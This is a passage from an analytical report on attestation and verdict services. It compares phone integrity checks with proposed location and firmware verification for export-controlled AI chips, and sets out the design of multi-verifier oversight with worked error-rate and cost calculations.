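Another problem is that Google competes with some of the companies whose products it judges. As Android Authority points out, Google's certification requirement excludes nearly every alternative operating system. This kind of exclusion was already a concern in both 2004 papers on property attestation.

The objection also applies to app stores. If a customer installs a bank's app from outside Google Play, Play Integrity reports the app as unrecognised and unlicensed. On newer phones, the bank also can't get the optional labels for that customer. A bank that wants the most informative verdicts therefore has a reason to send its customers to Google Play.

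Google replies, as it does about lockouts, that developers decide how to respond to a verdict. The reply has some merit, since Kia and Hyundai admitted GrapheneOS users by another method. But a developer's choice depends on what Google reports. The default response is equally empty for a GrapheneOS phone and an emulator, so a bank can't admit one and refuse the other without building a separate check. Most developers have little reason to do that for so few customers.

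In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for a related practice of preventing manufacturers that wanted its apps from selling phones with versions of Android it had not approved. That case concerned contracts with manufacturers, and no published decision appears to address whether Play Integrity's labels harm competition. Google could remove much of the objection by adding a label for phones with a locked bootloader and a recently patched system from any identified developer. A bank could still refuse such phones, but it would be judging the system's developer rather than relying on whether that developer had a licence for Google's apps.

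## How AI chip oversight compares with phones and cloud servers

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed that AI chips should prove that they are in an allowed location, run approved firmware, or have a required limit switched on. Proposals to verify location have advanced furthest, because the United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China and smugglers evade the restrictions. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Huang maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the rules.

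### How a chip can prove where it is

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that uses trusted "landmark servers":

1. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip replies with proof of its identity.
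3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose an owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server. If a signal makes the round trip between the server and the chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 km away. That rules out China, since even Hainan, the nearest province, is roughly 1,900 km away. A round trip of 15 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 2,250 km, so the chip could be in Hainan, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network.

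The delay can exceed this limit for many reasons, but it can never fall below it. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. The proxying attack used on phones doesn't work here because the relay adds delay. Copying the signing key would still work, since a smuggler could install the copy in a machine close to the server.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rates delay-based schemes as the most promising because they are hard to fake, although they are much less precise than GPS. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours them over inventory software and video inspections. Their accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification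 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not central Singapore from Johor Bahru in Malaysia.

The check also needs a reference value, in this case the chip's intended location. A firmware hash is the same for every chip running the same version, but the intended location differs from chip to chip and changes whenever someone sells or moves one. CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

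The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed software that lets an owner prove a simpler property, that a chip is not in China. This check would need no register of addresses and would reveal less about the owner's data centres. But it would miss a chip that an approved customer in Malaysia had passed to an unapproved customer there.

Even a perfect location check can miss remote use that concerns the overseer. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were using the internet to access American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These chips could be where their owners say they are, so they would pass the check.

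### Why approved firmware says nothing about the work

A verdict on firmware would not reveal this kind of use either. Firmware starts the chip, manages its hardware and lets it accept work from the server. The work arrives later, as programs and data that the firmware measurements don't cover. A GPU's measurements would stay the same if it switched from training a model to answering customers' questions, and they would not depend on whether the customer was a hospital or an army.

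An overseer could learn more by also measuring the server's software, as composite attestation does. The resulting hash might identify the training program. But the same program can train a small translation model or a very large general one, depending on the settings and data it reads after the measurement.

A limit on computation would need its own mechanism. If NVIDIA built a counter into the firmware, a firmware verdict could show that the counter was present, but the overseer would still need signed readings from it. The readings would also have to cover many chips. Suppose that an agreement caps each training run at 10²⁶ operations, and that a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

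- One chip in 100 days: about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations
- Chips needed to reach the cap in 100 days: about 29,000

An owner with 40,000 such chips could use them all for one prohibited run or divide them among 40 permitted ones. Each chip's counter would show the same total in both cases, so the overseer would have to know which chips had worked together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a dedicated processor intended to check claims of this kind, which existing firmware verdicts can't do.

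### What exists and what the law requires

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's verdicts on GPU firmware and drivers | Available to customers |
| Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's software for checking chips' identity and location | In use; NVIDIA plans to require it of some customers |
| Licences for exports of advanced chips to five more countries | Required by a US rule issued in November |
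| Checks for illegal diversion of exported chips | Proposed in the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law |
| Firmware verdicts for a regulator | Proposed by researchers |
| Proof that a chip has a required limit switched on | Proposed by researchers |

NVIDIA introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 and offers it free. In May 2026, it promoted the software as a way for customers to locate their GPUs, monitor their health and verify their integrity, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

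On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. They would use it to verify their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes reported that the requirement was already in force, but Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Both requirements are conditions of doing business with NVIDIA, which can change them.

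The law currently focuses on the sale. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported the release of an interim final rule on 16 November. The rule requires companies to have a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be routes for diversion. Unlike a verdict, which describes a chip after it arrives, a licence permits a shipment. The two may become linked in practice. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval.

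The Chip Security Act would add a legal duty to check chips after export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A House committee passed a later version in March 2026. Under its central requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable".

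The Commerce Department could implement the Act without requiring a verdict from any chip. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted definition clearly allows periodic on-site audits as the mechanism. The other options include location signals and "company attestations", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). "Company attestations" appears to mean statements by companies, not signatures from chips.

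The Act may soon pass as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Scott agreed to attach three bills on chip exports, the last approval they needed. The Chip Security Act is apparently one of them, since Newsroom America had listed it among three candidates in November. Congress had not yet released the final text, which could differ from the March version. If the Act became law at the end of 2026 with the same deadline, the checks would have to begin by the end of 2027. That is demanding but plausible, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that governments could put in place in about a year.

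No US law appears close to requiring proof that a limit is switched on. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the Act, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the text it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (which restricts a chip by location). NVIDIA opposes kill switches, arguing that hackers could use them to get into the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

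### The three settings compared

A phone verdict usually protects a service from its users, and a cloud verdict usually helps a customer trust the cloud operator. A chip verdict would give a government information about the chip's owner, which might be a large company or another state.

| | Phone | Rented server | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the device | The user | The cloud company | A company or a state |
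| What the owner gains by cheating | Use of an app, or money from fraud | A customer's secrets, or savings on maintenance | Restricted chips, or more computation than an agreement allows |
| Who has physical access | The user | The cloud company's staff | The owner, for the chip's whole life |
| Number of devices | Billions | Far fewer, in professional data centres | Probably millions, mostly in large data centres |
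| Who relies on the verdict | A bank or another app developer | The customer | A government or treaty partner |
| Cost of a false rejection | A customer can't pay or log in | A service doesn't start | An honest owner faces an inspection, loses a licence or stands accused of cheating |
| Cost of a false acceptance | Fraud, often on a few accounts | Someone reads the customer's data or model | Chips reach a restricted buyer, or a breach of a treaty goes unnoticed |
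| Vendor's own interest | Wants apps to trust certified Android phones, and competes with other systems | Wants customers to trust its cloud or processors | Sells chips to the owners its verdicts would judge |

A bank or a key store can withhold something that a failing device needs, but a regulator has nothing that a smuggled chip needs. The chip will keep computing even if it fails a check or its new owner blocks the check. Unless the chip has a limit that depends on a passing verdict, the regulator can use the verdict only to decide where to look. CSET similarly describes the benefits of location checks as generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the "significant shortcomings".

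The money at stake is also much greater. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million, or about $37,500 each, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If defeating an attestation check had cost them $3 million, that would have been only 1% of the chips' value.

### Why chips might be easier to oversee

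AI chips are easier to oversee than phones in some ways, because a government can send inspectors to data centres, while Google can't visit the owners of billions of phones. If 100,000 chips were spread over 100 sites, inspectors could check every site in a year by visiting two a week. They could also settle many false rejections on the spot, for example by comparing a GPU's serial number with its repair record.

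Inspectors don't need to visit every site to deter cheating. Suppose that owners have secretly emptied five of the 100 sites and inspectors visit 20 chosen at random:

chance of finding at least one empty site = 1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

This works only if owners can't predict the visits. Rehman objects that the Act's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. An owner who knew the schedule could fill an empty rack with chips borrowed from another site.

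Unlike banks, governments can also demand sales records, make exporters report suspicious customers, and refuse future licences. A company that wants to keep buying chips for years has more to lose from one proven violation than an anonymous fraudster with a cheap phone does.

Location checks may also be technically simpler than the dispute over them suggests. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't confirm this. Both statements could be true, since a system can be feasible but untested against smugglers.

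### Why they might be harder

The buyers of AI chips are not always as well known as they seem. AI Frontiers notes that exporters often sell to shell companies in countries without restrictions, and the chips then move on through smuggling networks. If the first address in the location register is a shell company's, the reference value is already wrong. Inspectors could discover this, but only if the local government lets them in.

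Giving each AI chip its own key, as is done with newer phones, offers less protection against a wealthy chip owner than against a typical phone owner. Suppose that extracting each key costs $1,000. That would deter almost any phone owner who just wants a banking app to work. Extracting the keys from the shipment of 8,000 chips would cost $8 million, less than 3% of the chips' value. The chip owner can also take chips apart and practise on spares for as long as necessary.

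An AI chip treaty between the United States and China would need both governments to trust verdicts about each other's chips, a problem that banks and cloud customers don't normally have. American export controls avoid it because they need American vendors' cooperation but not China's consent. The two rivals would start with little trust, since Beijing has denounced the proposed chip measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). If NVIDIA signed the verdicts, China might suspect that this American competitor could fail sound Chinese data centres under political pressure. The United States might have similar doubts about verdicts from a Chinese vendor.

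The United States has reason to worry about NVIDIA too, because the company could lose a valuable customer if a check fails. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years increasing NVIDIA's profits at the expense of national security, and Scott asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Neither remark is evidence that NVIDIA has ever falsified a check. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the location servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

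However, NVIDIA sometimes has reason to support stricter checks. If governments threaten to close whole markets, it may need credible checks to keep selling there. NVIDIA announced its new requirement two weeks after the Commerce Department's rule and three days before Huang testified, so political pressure probably contributed. But a company in that position wants checks that are strict enough to satisfy the government and that its customers nearly always pass, and these may not be the checks that catch the most smugglers.

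Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that location tracking would create new vulnerabilities and burden trusted American firms while doing little to stop foreign competitors. Hoefer would rather improve customer vetting, oversight of resellers, monitoring of cloud services and cooperation with allies. Cloud monitoring addresses remote use, which location checks miss. Vetting is weaker against a convincing shell company, and in that case the first warning could be a chip that fails to respond from its approved address. Location checks and Hoefer's alternatives address different failures, so an overseer has little reason to choose only one.

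### Which lessons carry over

The record on faulty reference values applies almost unchanged to AI chip oversight, partly because some of the devices in that record are AI chips. If an overseer had used NVIDIA's verdicts to check firmware, a repaired Hopper GPU with an old driver would have failed for the overseer too. Location checks would add a similar problem. If a company moved 1,000 chips to a new building before anyone updated the register, all 1,000 could fail on the same day.

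Strict rules can also burden honest users. Rudometkin told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance, and feared that the new export rules might end up "vilifying an entire region". GrapheneOS users make a similar complaint about certification. A false accusation against a state could do more lasting harm than a blocked payment, so an overseer should be slower than a bank to act on a single failed check.

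The existing services are a much poorer guide to how often determined cheaters would succeed. A state that found a way to falsify chip verdicts would keep it secret and use it sparingly, unlike the phone owners who share their methods on forums. Years without a known bypass would therefore be weaker evidence of security for chips than for phones.

A chip regulator would also get less feedback than a bank does, because defrauded customers complain but nobody reports a successful smuggling operation. The regulator will rarely learn about false acceptances unless inspectors also visit some sites where every chip has passed.

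Outages matter less if the verdict only informs the overseer. Moving a large cluster or completing a major training run takes much longer than a few hours, so a regulator can usually wait for the verifier to recover. If chips needed a current verdict to keep working, a 32-hour outage like Play Integrity's in 2023 could idle 100,000 GPUs for 3.2 million GPU-hours, worth $6.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Longer-lasting verdicts would reduce that loss but also let smuggled chips run for longer.

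## Designing a verdict service for AI chip oversight

A government that wanted verdicts on AI chips could change each feature of the commercial services that has caused trouble on phones and servers. Researchers have proposed some of these changes for AI chips, while others are only inferences from the commercial record.

| Design choice | Failure behind it | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
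| An independent verifier, or several | Vendors judge their own products and customers | Proposed by CSET and, for groups of states, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* |
| Published, versioned criteria | "Strong integrity" had two meanings at once | Inference; a draft format has some of the necessary fields |
| Notice and grace periods | Intel can make a server "OutOfDate" in a day | Intel suggests grace periods for cloud customers; inference for AI chips |
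| Stored permission for when no verdict arrives | Verifiers go offline | Proposed for chips that need a licence to run |
| Graded consequences | Sound GPUs failed after a repair | Partly proposed by Avellar |
| Appeal and re-inspection | Pixel owners never got an official explanation | Inference |
| Retained evidence | Nobody can reconstruct an old verdict | Inference; the same draft format has an optional field for it |
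| Public logs | Definitions change without a trace in the verdict | Mostly inference |

### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA could start a verdict service soonest because it already has the reference values, the software and the certificates. But it would be judging its own customers, and foreign governments might not trust it. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator had met NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. The regulator cited unnamed American experts for the claim that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. The quoted passage includes no evidence, but the accusation shows how China might receive a verdict service run by NVIDIA.

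*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues for public oversight partly because a government agency has no chips to sell, but warns that governments could use the same mechanisms for surveillance and that companies may fear for their trade secrets. An agency also needs staff. According to Avellar, BIS was struggling in July 2026 to carry out even its existing checks, and the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would not fully close the gap.

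The BIS-certified third party that CSET recommends would be independent of the chip maker, although no system for accrediting outside auditors exists yet. It would still be tied to the US government, which is acceptable for American export controls but not for a treaty with China.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that states in a treaty share control. Chips could trust location servers run by several countries, and a licence to run could need signatures from any one of a group of governments, a majority, or all of them. The same three options apply to verdicts. The two sides might each choose one verifier and agree on a third. Three verifiers would cost more to staff and would also increase the risk of a leak, because every verifier that turns measurements into properties sees the full configuration.

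### What three verifiers would change

Suppose that each verifier wrongly fails 0.5% of sound chips and wrongly passes 5% of unsound ones, and that their errors are independent. If a chip must pass all three,

false rejections = 1 − 0.995³ ≈ 1.49%, and false acceptances = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

If two passes out of three are enough, a sound chip fails only when at least two verifiers are wrong about it:

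false rejections = 3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ ≈ 0.0075%

false acceptances = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

If one pass is enough, almost no sound chips fail, but 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3% of unsound chips pass. For 100,000 chips, of which 100 are unsound, the results are:

| Rule | Sound chips that fail | Unsound chips that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 500 | 5 |
| Three verifiers, all must pass the chip | 1,491 | Almost none |
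| Three verifiers, two must pass the chip | 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| Three verifiers, one must pass the chip | Almost none | 14 |

The two-of-three rule passes fewer unsound chips and fails fewer sound ones than a single verifier does. About 93% of the chips that fail under the rule are unsound, compared with 16% for a single verifier with the same error rates as each of the three.

The two-of-three rule is also the best protection against deliberate errors, because a dishonest verifier would need a second verifier to cooperate. Deliberate errors matter more when governments run the verifiers. If all three had to agree, any one of them could fail a rival's sound chips, whereas if one pass were enough, a government could approve its own unsound chips.

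### Why the verifiers might all be wrong together

These figures don't hold if the three verifiers rely on the same manufacturer. All three will fail a repaired GPU if NVIDIA's reference values for it are wrong, and all three will accept forged evidence if someone copies a GPU's signing key.

Suppose that four-fifths of each verifier's errors come from keys and reference values that all three share. Each verifier is still wrong exactly as often as before:

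| Rule | False rejections, four-fifths shared | False acceptances, four-fifths shared | False rejections, all shared | False acceptances, all shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass the chip | 0.70% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Two must pass the chip | 0.40% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| One must pass the chip | 0.40% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 5% |

Requiring all three verifiers to agree now lets through 4% of unsound chips instead of 0.0125%, about 320 times as many. If the verifiers shared every error, three would catch no more unsound chips than one.

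Verifiers can share code and results as well as a manufacturer's data. *TrustMee* points out that verifiers may include other suppliers' code, such as Intel's library for checking quotes, so one bug could affect verifiers in different countries. In the composite format that Kostal and colleagues propose, the GPU's status comes from NVIDIA's verifier, so three services that issued composite verdicts in this format could all be repeating one NVIDIA result.

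Even a government's control over its own key may depend on the chip maker. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes licences that a regulator signs and the chip checks. The chip's firmware would contain the regulator's public key, and the chip maker's signature protects that firmware from changes. Someone with the chip maker's signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that, under a treaty, a distrusted chip designer might similarly abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates. It suggests that the parties would need a secure way to revoke the designer's key.

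Three verifiers that read the same evidence protect an overseer against a dishonest verifier but not against false evidence. To guard against false evidence, the overseer needs evidence from another source. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of by a stored key, which an owner might extract. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but it would still have to work on thousands of GPUs whose owners were trying to defeat it.

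Electricity use is another source of evidence. A smuggler with a copied key can imitate a chip's signature but would have to use power to imitate its work. But power readings are crude. Ansari notes that they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other signals, and that nobody has published a false positive rate. An inspector who reads the firmware directly from a few chips gets better evidence, but only about those chips on that day.

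The money for a third verifier might therefore be better spent on a different kind of check. If the treaty partners want three verifiers for political reasons, they should at least not have all three fetch their reference values from one company. Independent experts could examine the firmware's source code, compile it themselves and publish the resulting hash. The chip maker would have to show them the source, which NVIDIA might refuse to do.

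### Published criteria with version numbers

A chip verdict should identify the version of the criterion it applies. Kostal and colleagues already provide fields for the verifier's identity, the policies it used and the number that identifies Intel's reference data.

The overseer could publish each criterion in words, such as "runs approved firmware with the computation counter switched on", together with its starting date and a hash of the list of reference values. In a dispute, an arbitrator could obtain the list and confirm that its hash matched the published one. Publishing the hash instead of the list keeps the approved firmware versions secret, but an owner could still work out from the wording what the verifier doesn't check.

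New criteria need a trial period, during which the verifier could apply both the old and new criteria to every chip for a month but count only the old result. If 8% of chips passed the old criteria and failed the new ones, the overseer could examine some of them before the change affected any owner. Google advises app developers to do something similar, and such a trial might have revealed Intel's excessive requirements in 2025 before they affected anyone's status. CSET recommends a testing period for location checks as a whole, in which companies choose their own methods before BIS decides whether to mandate any. However, chips that only the new criteria would catch continue to pass during a trial.

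Someone also has to approve changes to the criterion for a passing verdict. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the power to change a chip's rules could belong to anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. Requiring a quorum prevents one government from rewriting the criterion to hurt a rival, but a quorum may take weeks to respond to a leaked key. One solution is to let any member impose an emergency change that expires after 14 days unless the others confirm it.

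### Notice and grace periods

Owners need time to install patches. Unlike in Intel's seven-month sample policy, the period should start when the overseer publishes the new baseline.

The time allowed for an update should depend on the flaw. An overseer could allow 60 days for most flaws but only seven for one that lets an owner forge evidence, just as Intel's customers can write policies that test for particular security advisories. Until the deadline, the verdict should read "meets version 6; version 7 required from 1 March" rather than "pass".

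A grace period for installing patches is riskier for an overseer than for a cloud customer, because an AI chip's owner may want to exploit the flaw, and announcing a patch helps reveal where the flaw is. The grace period should therefore apply only to late updates, not to altered firmware or a missing limit.

### What happens when no verdict arrives

If verdicts only inform the overseer, the overseer can usually wait out an outage. If one site does not respond while 99 others do, the overseer should call the site's owner, and send an inspector if the site stays unresponsive for two days.

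Waiting is harder if chips need a licence to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains why the licence has to expire. The owner controls what reaches the chip and so can block a "stop" message, but can't get a new licence by blocking messages.

In the design from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, each licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own identifier so that the chip won't accept it twice, and allows a fixed number of clock cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a week's licence would allow about 9 × 10¹⁴. Counting cycles means that the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. The chip could also store several licences, so a short outage would not interrupt its work. The cost is that

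longest run without the regulator's consent = number of stored licences × length of each

Four one-week licences would cover every outage in the vendors' published records. They would also let a smuggled chip run for four weeks after the regulator stopped issuing new licences.

A chip could still do limited work after its last licence expires. Ansari describes a proposal to reduce GPUs to 1% of their performance, which would make a cluster of 10,000 about as useful as one of 100. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a "baseline ruleset" that always permits some work, such as running a model that authorities have approved or using a cluster too small to be dangerous. This limits the power of whoever issues the licences. But it's hard to make owners update these permanent permissions, so a loophole could last as long as the chip.

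When several parties share control, the service may also give no answer because one of them does not respond. Ansari lists how to treat an unresponsive signatory as an open question in proposals that require several parties to approve a training run. One silent government could block everyone else under a unanimity rule, but not under a majority rule.

### Graded consequences

An automatic shutdown would disable a chip for a missing file just as it would for smuggling. It also gives whoever controls it great power. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it concentrates geopolitical leverage, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't remotely disable nuclear facilities.

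Avellar proposes using a cheap remote check first, then a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. The remote check detects a possible violation, which only an investigation can confirm. Cost supports this order. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner), CSET's Jacob Feldgoise describes a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based location checks in any of them. Video is cheaper than a visit, but Avellar warns that an owner could stage it or use AI to fake the feed.

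*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), which deals with AI agents rather than chips, lists four responses to a failed or uncertain check: rejection, quarantine, limited operation, or a formal challenge. Applied to chips, the responses might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Result | Possible innocent cause | First response | If nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
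| No verdict | Outage | Retry and try another verifier | Visit after two days |
| No reference value | New firmware | Ask the chip maker for the value | Inspect a sample |
| Measurement differs from the reference value | Repair | Request the repair record and keep the chip in place | Inspect within 48 hours |
| Missing patch | Slow maintenance | Start the grace period | Suspend new licences |
| Wrong location | Unregistered move | Visit without warning | Begin a smuggling investigation |
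| Revoked key | Leak affecting a whole batch | Identify the chip in person | Retire it |

The second and third rows depend on the difference between a measurement that has no reference value and one that conflicts with its reference value. A simple "fail" does not show this difference. Kostal and colleagues include separate lists for the two, which they call "unmatched" and "mismatched" measurements.

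Graded responses need more staff than a shutdown and leave more room for favouritism. A large chip buyer might persuade officials to accept its explanations while a small one gets an inspection. Fixed deadlines for each step would reduce this risk.

### Appeals and retained evidence

An owner can't contest a verdict without knowing the reason for it, as the owners of the decertified Pixels found. A chip verdict should include an error code and, where secrecy allows, identify the measurement that failed. The owner could then ask for another check and, if the chip failed again, an inspection by people who don't work for the verifier.

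The notice has to reach the right company, but a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Feldgoise tells Tavenner. CSET's proposal for a single body that always knows each chip's intended location would also make it easier to find that company.

The disputed chip must still be available when the inspector arrives. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that parts fail often enough in large clusters that operators regularly swap them. A dishonest owner could therefore claim that the chip broke and was scrapped. To prevent this, owners should have to keep any disputed chip until the case closes, even if it is broken. Honest owners would have to pay for storage, but the overseer could compensate those who won their appeals.

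The verifier should also keep the original evidence. If each chip sends 20 kilobytes a day, 100,000 chips would produce 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Confidentiality is a bigger problem than storage, because the archive would show exactly which firmware every chip had run. The verifier could encrypt each record so that opening it required two keys, one held by the owner and the other by an arbitrator. If the owner refused to use its key during an appeal, it would lose the appeal.

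Old evidence becomes more important if someone compromises a key that vouches for many others. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* recommends replacing that key through a separate channel, withdrawing trust from everything that depended on it, preserving the records from the suspect period, and reconsidering the decisions made then. An overseer could reconsider those decisions only if it had kept the evidence behind each "pass" or "fail" verdict.

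### Public logs

A verifier could secretly relax a rule for one country or add a reference value for one customer. A public log would make this harder to hide. Each new entry would change a running hash, much as each measurement changes a TPM register. If several governments kept copies of the latest hash, altering an old entry would produce a hash that didn't match their copies. The log would contain each version of the criterion, the hash of each list of reference values, every revocation and every outage. It could also include the number of chips that passed, failed and later won an appeal. Outsiders could use those numbers to calculate false rejection rates, at least for owners who appealed. The commercial services don't appear to publish such rates.

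Individual verdicts are more sensitive, because a list of failed chips could reveal the size of a data centre or show attackers where to find old firmware. Even totals can reveal this if a country has only one large site. The log could contain a hash of each verdict rather than the verdict itself, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could guess the verdict. An owner could later prove what its verdict was without revealing anyone else's.

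*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also proposes that authorities prove how they have used their powers. A state might prove that it had issued no licence for a particular chip, which would show that the chip could not be running. Proving that a licence was never issued is harder than producing one that was, and a complete log would help. But a log can't prevent collusion, and it will contain false entries if every organisation that runs or judges the system takes part.

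### One cluster in a bad week

Suppose an honest owner has 10,000 GPUs, each checked at 9 a.m. every day, and three things go wrong. Over the weekend, the owner installs a firmware fix on 400 GPUs, which changes their measurements before the manufacturer has updated its reference values. A verifier is down from Wednesday morning to Thursday morning. On Friday, a new baseline requires a patch that none of the GPUs has.

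Under the first design, the manufacturer runs the only verifier, and a GPU stops unless it has a passing verdict from the last 24 hours. Under the alternative, two of three verifiers must pass a chip. This design also includes four weeks of stored licences, graded responses and a 60-day grace period.

| Day | One fail-closed vendor service | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The 400 repaired GPUs fail and stop | The same 400 fail at all three verifiers but keep running; the owner sends the repair records |
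| Wednesday | All 10,000 GPUs stop | Two verifiers keep working; inspectors examine 20 of the 400 GPUs |
| Thursday | The verifier returns with corrected reference values, and every GPU passes | The 400 GPUs pass, and the case closes |
| Friday | All 10,000 fail the new baseline and stop | All 10,000 pass under the old version, with a date for the new one |
| Weekend | The owner patches 5,000 GPUs a day; half restart on Saturday and half on Sunday | The owner patches GPUs in small groups |

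The vendor service costs the owner:

- Monday to Wednesday: 400 GPUs × 48 hours = 19,200 GPU-hours
- Wednesday to Thursday: 10,000 × 24 = 240,000
- Friday to Sunday: 10,000 × 24 + 5,000 × 24 = 360,000

That is 619,200 GPU-hours, or 37% of the week's capacity, worth about $1.24 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Under the alternative, the inspection might take 20 GPUs out of service for eight hours, and patching might take an hour for each of the 10,000 GPUs. Together, that is 10,160 GPU-hours, worth about $20,000.

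The extra verifiers did not help the owner on Monday, because all three verifiers used the same faulty reference values. The graded response kept the GPUs running. The extra verifiers did help on Wednesday, when one was missing, but each GPU then had to pass both of the others. At the error rates assumed earlier, about 100 sound GPUs would fail on the first attempt and one would fail again on a retry. If the manufacturer's data server had failed instead, all three verifiers might have stopped, and the GPUs would have relied on their stored licences.

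### Whether the extra time helps cheaters

This comparison favours the alternative because the owner is honest. Suppose instead that the owner invented the repair and had altered the 400 GPUs to disable a limit on computation. Unless the owner had also disabled the shutdown, the fail-closed service would have stopped the GPUs on Monday. The alternative would have let them run until Wednesday, giving the owner two days to restore the original firmware or move the GPUs. Rehman objects to predictable inspections for a similar reason.

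Part of the reply is that an appeal should delay the punishment but not the investigation. Monday's evidence is already in the archive, and the owner must keep all 400 GPUs in place. If 40 of them still had altered firmware on Wednesday, a random sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one. An owner who restored every GPU would escape that test, but would still have to produce convincing records of a repair that never took place. Ansari argues that this is the right standard against states, because no chip can resist every attack, but an attack can leave evidence for inspectors to find.

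How much the delay matters depends on what the chips can do in the meantime:

extra computation = chips × operations a second × seconds of delay

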